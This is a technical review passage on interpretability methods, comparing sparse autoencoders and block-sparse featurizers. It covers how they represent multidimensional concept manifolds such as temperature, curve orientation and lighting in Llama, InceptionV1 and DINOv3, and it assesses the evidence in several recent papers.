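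Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) explain in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* why training might favour tiling. If a feature fills $d$ dimensions but only $k < d$ latents may be active for it, the number of directions needed to keep the error within $\varepsilon$ grows at least in proportion to $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$. With one active latent, halving the error takes about twice as many directions for a circle and four times as many for a three-dimensional feature. Once $k$ reaches $d$, $d$ directions are enough.

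An L1 penalty favors extra directions even when the existing ones can reconstruct the feature exactly. A point halfway between two perpendicular directions incurs a smaller penalty when it has its own direction, because one active unit can then represent it instead of two equally active ones. This doesn't apply to autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest activities, as many recent ones do.

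### Sparse autoencoders preserve the shape in pieces

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* first tests autoencoders on artificial data. The data space has 128 dimensions and contains 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals. Each data point is the sum of points from four of them. Autoencoders with 512 latents captured the manifolds best with about four active latents, even though four of these manifolds together span about ten dimensions on average. With many more active latents, the representation became diluted.

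They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on the language model Llama-3.1-8B and studied concepts such as temperature, colour, days of the week and years. For each concept, they added latents to a group one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed the manifold. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions in the manifold's subspace. The autoencoders had therefore preserved the shapes, but mostly in diluted form, so the paper's answer to the question in its title is largely no.

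The manifolds came from sentences such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", in which only the number changed. Any network that distinguishes temperatures gradually would produce a smooth curve for these sentences, so the curve alone is weak evidence that temperature is a unit of the network's computation. The interventions are more convincing, because when the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the probabilities of words such as "cold" and "warm" also changed smoothly.

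Many latents responded to a limited range of a concept, but some latents for years responded to years ending in a particular digit. Such a latent is spread widely along the timeline, but it is compact if years ending in the same digit count as similar.

Latents that cover the same manifold can be hard to find, because their directions need not be similar. The researchers instead looked at which latents are active together, using a model that fits a coupling to each pair. The coupling is positive if the two latents tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for the other latents. Couplings should be positive in a captured manifold, negative in a shattered one, and mixed in a diluted one. The method recovered the groups for temperature and colour, and found a new one related to measurement uncertainty. The researchers call this grouping a workaround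 and would prefer methods that learn the groups directly.

### Sparsity over groups of latents

Block-sparse featurizers are one such method. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed them at the AI company Goodfire with university researchers, and applied them to vision models. They divide the latents into blocks of $b$ and reconstruct an activation as

$$\hat x = \sum_{g\,\in\,\text{active blocks}} z_g D_g,$$

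where $D_g$ contains the $b$ directions of block $g$ and $z_g$ contains their activities. Only the $k$ blocks with the largest norm $\|z_g\|$ stay active. Within an active block, all $b$ activities can take any value. The norm indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block indicates which version of it is present. With $b = 1$, the method reduces to a sparse autoencoder whose latents can be negative.

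Most sparse autoencoders use a ReLU, which sets negative activities to zero. Two perpendicular directions with non-negative activities can reach only a quarter of a circle, so the autoencoder needs more latents to cover the rest. Block-sparse featurizers omit the ReLU, so two latents can cover the whole circle. In an earlier multidimensional method, removing a similar rectifier and selecting whole blocks by their norm raised the share of variance recovered on artificial data from 0.71 to 0.85. Fel and colleagues made both changes together, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from removing the rectifier.

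Individual latents in a block have no special meaning, because rotating the block's axes changes neither the norm nor the reconstruction. This differs from the privileged axes found in brains and neural networks. The axes used to describe a block are the directions in which its contributions vary most.

On artificial data with 128 known factors, half of them curved, a single block recovered 93% to 97% of a factor's variance. A sparse autoencoder recovered 53%, even though it could use its best latents, one for each dimension of the factor. Because the data exactly matched the method's assumption, this result shows that the algorithm works when its assumption holds, but doesn't show that networks are built this way.

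*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) independently tested one version of the method on similar data, with less favourable results. Blocks recovered 77% of the variance on average, against 36% for single latents and up to 65% for grouped latents. Some factors still split between two blocks, which tended to represent perpendicular parts of the same shape. Every factor fitted into one block in at least one of ten training runs, so the splitting depended partly on chance. A block could also merge up to three unrelated one-dimensional features, which would make it polysemantic.

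Blocks were also trained on DINOv3 and CLIP. Most features there were split among several blocks, and the effect on a feature was visible only when quite a few blocks were removed at once.

### How many dimensions does a concept need?

Larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so reconstruction can't determine the right size. Fel and colleagues instead counted the bits needed to transmit an activation,

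$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_{\text{code}} + L_{\text{residual}} + \frac{L_{\text{dictionary}}}{N}.$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to name the $k$ active blocks out of $G$. The other terms cover the activities in those blocks, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary, whose bits are spread over $N$ activations. Naming 16 of 4,096 blocks takes 148 bits. If each block contains three latents, naming the same 48 latents individually out of 12,288 takes 449 bits.

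For DINOv3, the researchers tolerated an error of 20% of the variance, because classification and segmentation got little worse at that level. In the version with perpendicular directions in each block, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, and these were shorter than those from single directions for every number of blocks and active blocks tested. At equal numbers of blocks, larger blocks have more directions available, but the measure adds these extra directions to the description length.

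The advantage depends on the version, though. When the encoder and decoder could differ, the best block size was between one and three, so single directions were sometimes as good as any block. The researchers note that the minima are shallow, and they trust the general trend more than any particular size.

Stable rank measures how much of each block the concepts use. It is 1 if a block varies along only one direction and $b$ if it varies equally along all $b$ of its dimensions. The average stable rank levelled off near three even for blocks with 16 dimensions, which is the basis for the claim that visual concepts are usually two- to four-dimensional.

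The same paper also reports a much larger number, the effective rank, which gives more weight to the weaker directions. It was about 60 to 66% of the available dimensions in two of the three versions, or about ten dimensions for blocks of 16. Most of the variation in a typical block may therefore lie along a few directions, with a long tail of smaller variation along the others. It is unclear whether the tail belongs to the concept or comes from other features that the block has absorbed. The evidence for more than one dimension is stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

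### Curves in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) contains a family of curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. Sparse autoencoders had filled most of the gaps between these ranges with latents that also detect curves locally. Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional block that was active for curves of all orientations, and interpreted both the neurons and the latents as fragments of one curve manifold.

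As the researchers rotated an artificial curve through 360 degrees, the block's activity traced a closed loop. They split this loop into harmonics that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn, so the second is the same for curves 180 degrees apart. These harmonics carried 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively. When the researchers replaced everything but the first harmonic with noise, the second and third each fell to about 0.04%, so the block itself doesn't create them.

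A ring of local detectors also produces the harmonics. If each unit's response follows the formula that Sengupta and colleagues derived for tiling a ring, and each unit is active over a third of the circle, the units' joint activity has 61% of its variance in the first harmonic, 30% in the second and 8% in the third. The harmonics therefore do not show that the single manifold is more fundamental than the local detectors, and the block and the detectors can be two descriptions of the same activity.

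The network's own neurons already tiled orientation before anyone trained an autoencoder on them. This also complicates the researchers' claim that the many curve latents are an artefact of sparse autoencoders, although the mathematics does show that limiting the number of active latents encourages tiling.

### Light and shadow in DINOv3

Fel and colleagues looked for concepts that don't depend on particular objects by rendering twelve 3D models, including a cow and a teapot, under a simulated sun that moved around them. They ranked the blocks of a featurizer trained on DINOv3 by how closely each block's activity followed the lighting. One block tracked how much sunlight reached the object, and another tracked the amount of cast shadow. Both were active for all twelve models, and the norm of the sunlight block followed the true brightness at every height of the sun.

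Rendering is a good test because the experimenters control the lighting exactly. The result shows that DINOv3 represents illumination separately from the identity of the object. It is weaker evidence that blocks are needed, because the norm is a single number and a single latent could in principle follow brightness as well. The researchers expect a sparse autoencoder to split lighting into many latents by region and intensity, but they don't show results from one on these renderings.

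A unit that responds to lighting would probably get a poor monosemanticity score, like a latent for the colour red, because a sunlit cow and a sunlit teapot are far apart under any similarity measure based on objects.

### Labelling a slice and labelling a whole

Local units have a practical advantage because one phrase and a few example images can describe each of them. They also have biological precedents in place cells and in V1 neurons, which tile the orientations of edges. The face neurons described earlier, however, respond in proportion to a face's position along an axis, which is closer to the two coordinates than to the ring.

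Fel and colleagues compare a block to a complex cell in V1, which combines several filters with the same orientation. The complex cell's response corresponds to the norm of a block and indicates that an edge is present, but not its exact position. A block-sparse featurizer also keeps the position, so a block resembles a small group of neurons more than a single neuron.

A block needs both a name and a description of what varies within it. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, show a DINOv3 block for arches in which one region responds to the bottom of an arch and another to the top. "Arch" is a fair label for the block, but it isn't enough to predict where in the block a given image patch will fall. In the image generator SDXL, moving around in a pretzel block produced pretzels with different twists, but the axes of the researchers'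 grid had no simple meaning.

Some blocks are hard to label. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) trained featurizers with 75 blocks on DINOv3 and had AI reviewers judge pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block. The regions shared a specific meaning, such as an object type or a material, in only 60% of pairs. The figure rose to 93% when training also used outlines of labelled objects. Seventy-five blocks is very few for everything in a photograph, so the blocks trained without outlines may have had to combine unrelated things. The comparison didn't include an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so it doesn't show that single latents would have been clearer.

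Which of the two descriptions to use depends partly on the purpose. One local unit is enough to tell whether an image contains a curve bulging to the upper left, but finding out how a network represents orientation, or removing orientation from its activity, requires the whole ring or the block.

### Narrow spread and fragments

Scores that reward a narrow spread can't distinguish a unit that represents a clean, specific concept from one that represents a fragment of a larger concept. If an autoencoder replaces its 12 orientation latents with 24, each responds to images that are more alike, so the average score should rise even though the underlying network hasn't changed. Such scores would also favour sparse autoencoders over block-sparse featurizers, because a block that covers a whole concept necessarily has a wider spread than the concept's fragments.

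A wide spread is ambiguous too, as with the neuron that responds to toilet rolls and dogs. The average distance is 90 degrees both for a unit that responds equally to all orientations and for one that responds only to two narrow arcs on opposite sides of the circle.

One remedy is to measure spread relative to the concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* defines a latent's receptive field spread as the average distance between the points on a manifold that activate it, divided by the average distance between any two points on that manifold. This ratio is about 0.1 for one of the 12 local units and 1 for a unit that is active for every orientation. The ratio identifies fragments only if the experimenter already knows the concept and can vary it, as with rendered curves or a simulated sun.

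For unknown concepts, training several autoencoders with different random starting values might help show whether a latent represents a separate concept or a fragment of a continuous one. A continuous circle has no natural boundaries, so each autoencoder could divide it at different places, whereas a latent for a separate concept should have much the same boundaries in each autoencoder. In the language model experiments, individual latents matched poorly between autoencoders, but the shapes they jointly traced on a known manifold matched well. Latents can be unstable for other reasons, so a shifting boundary would suggest, but not prove, that a latent is a fragment.
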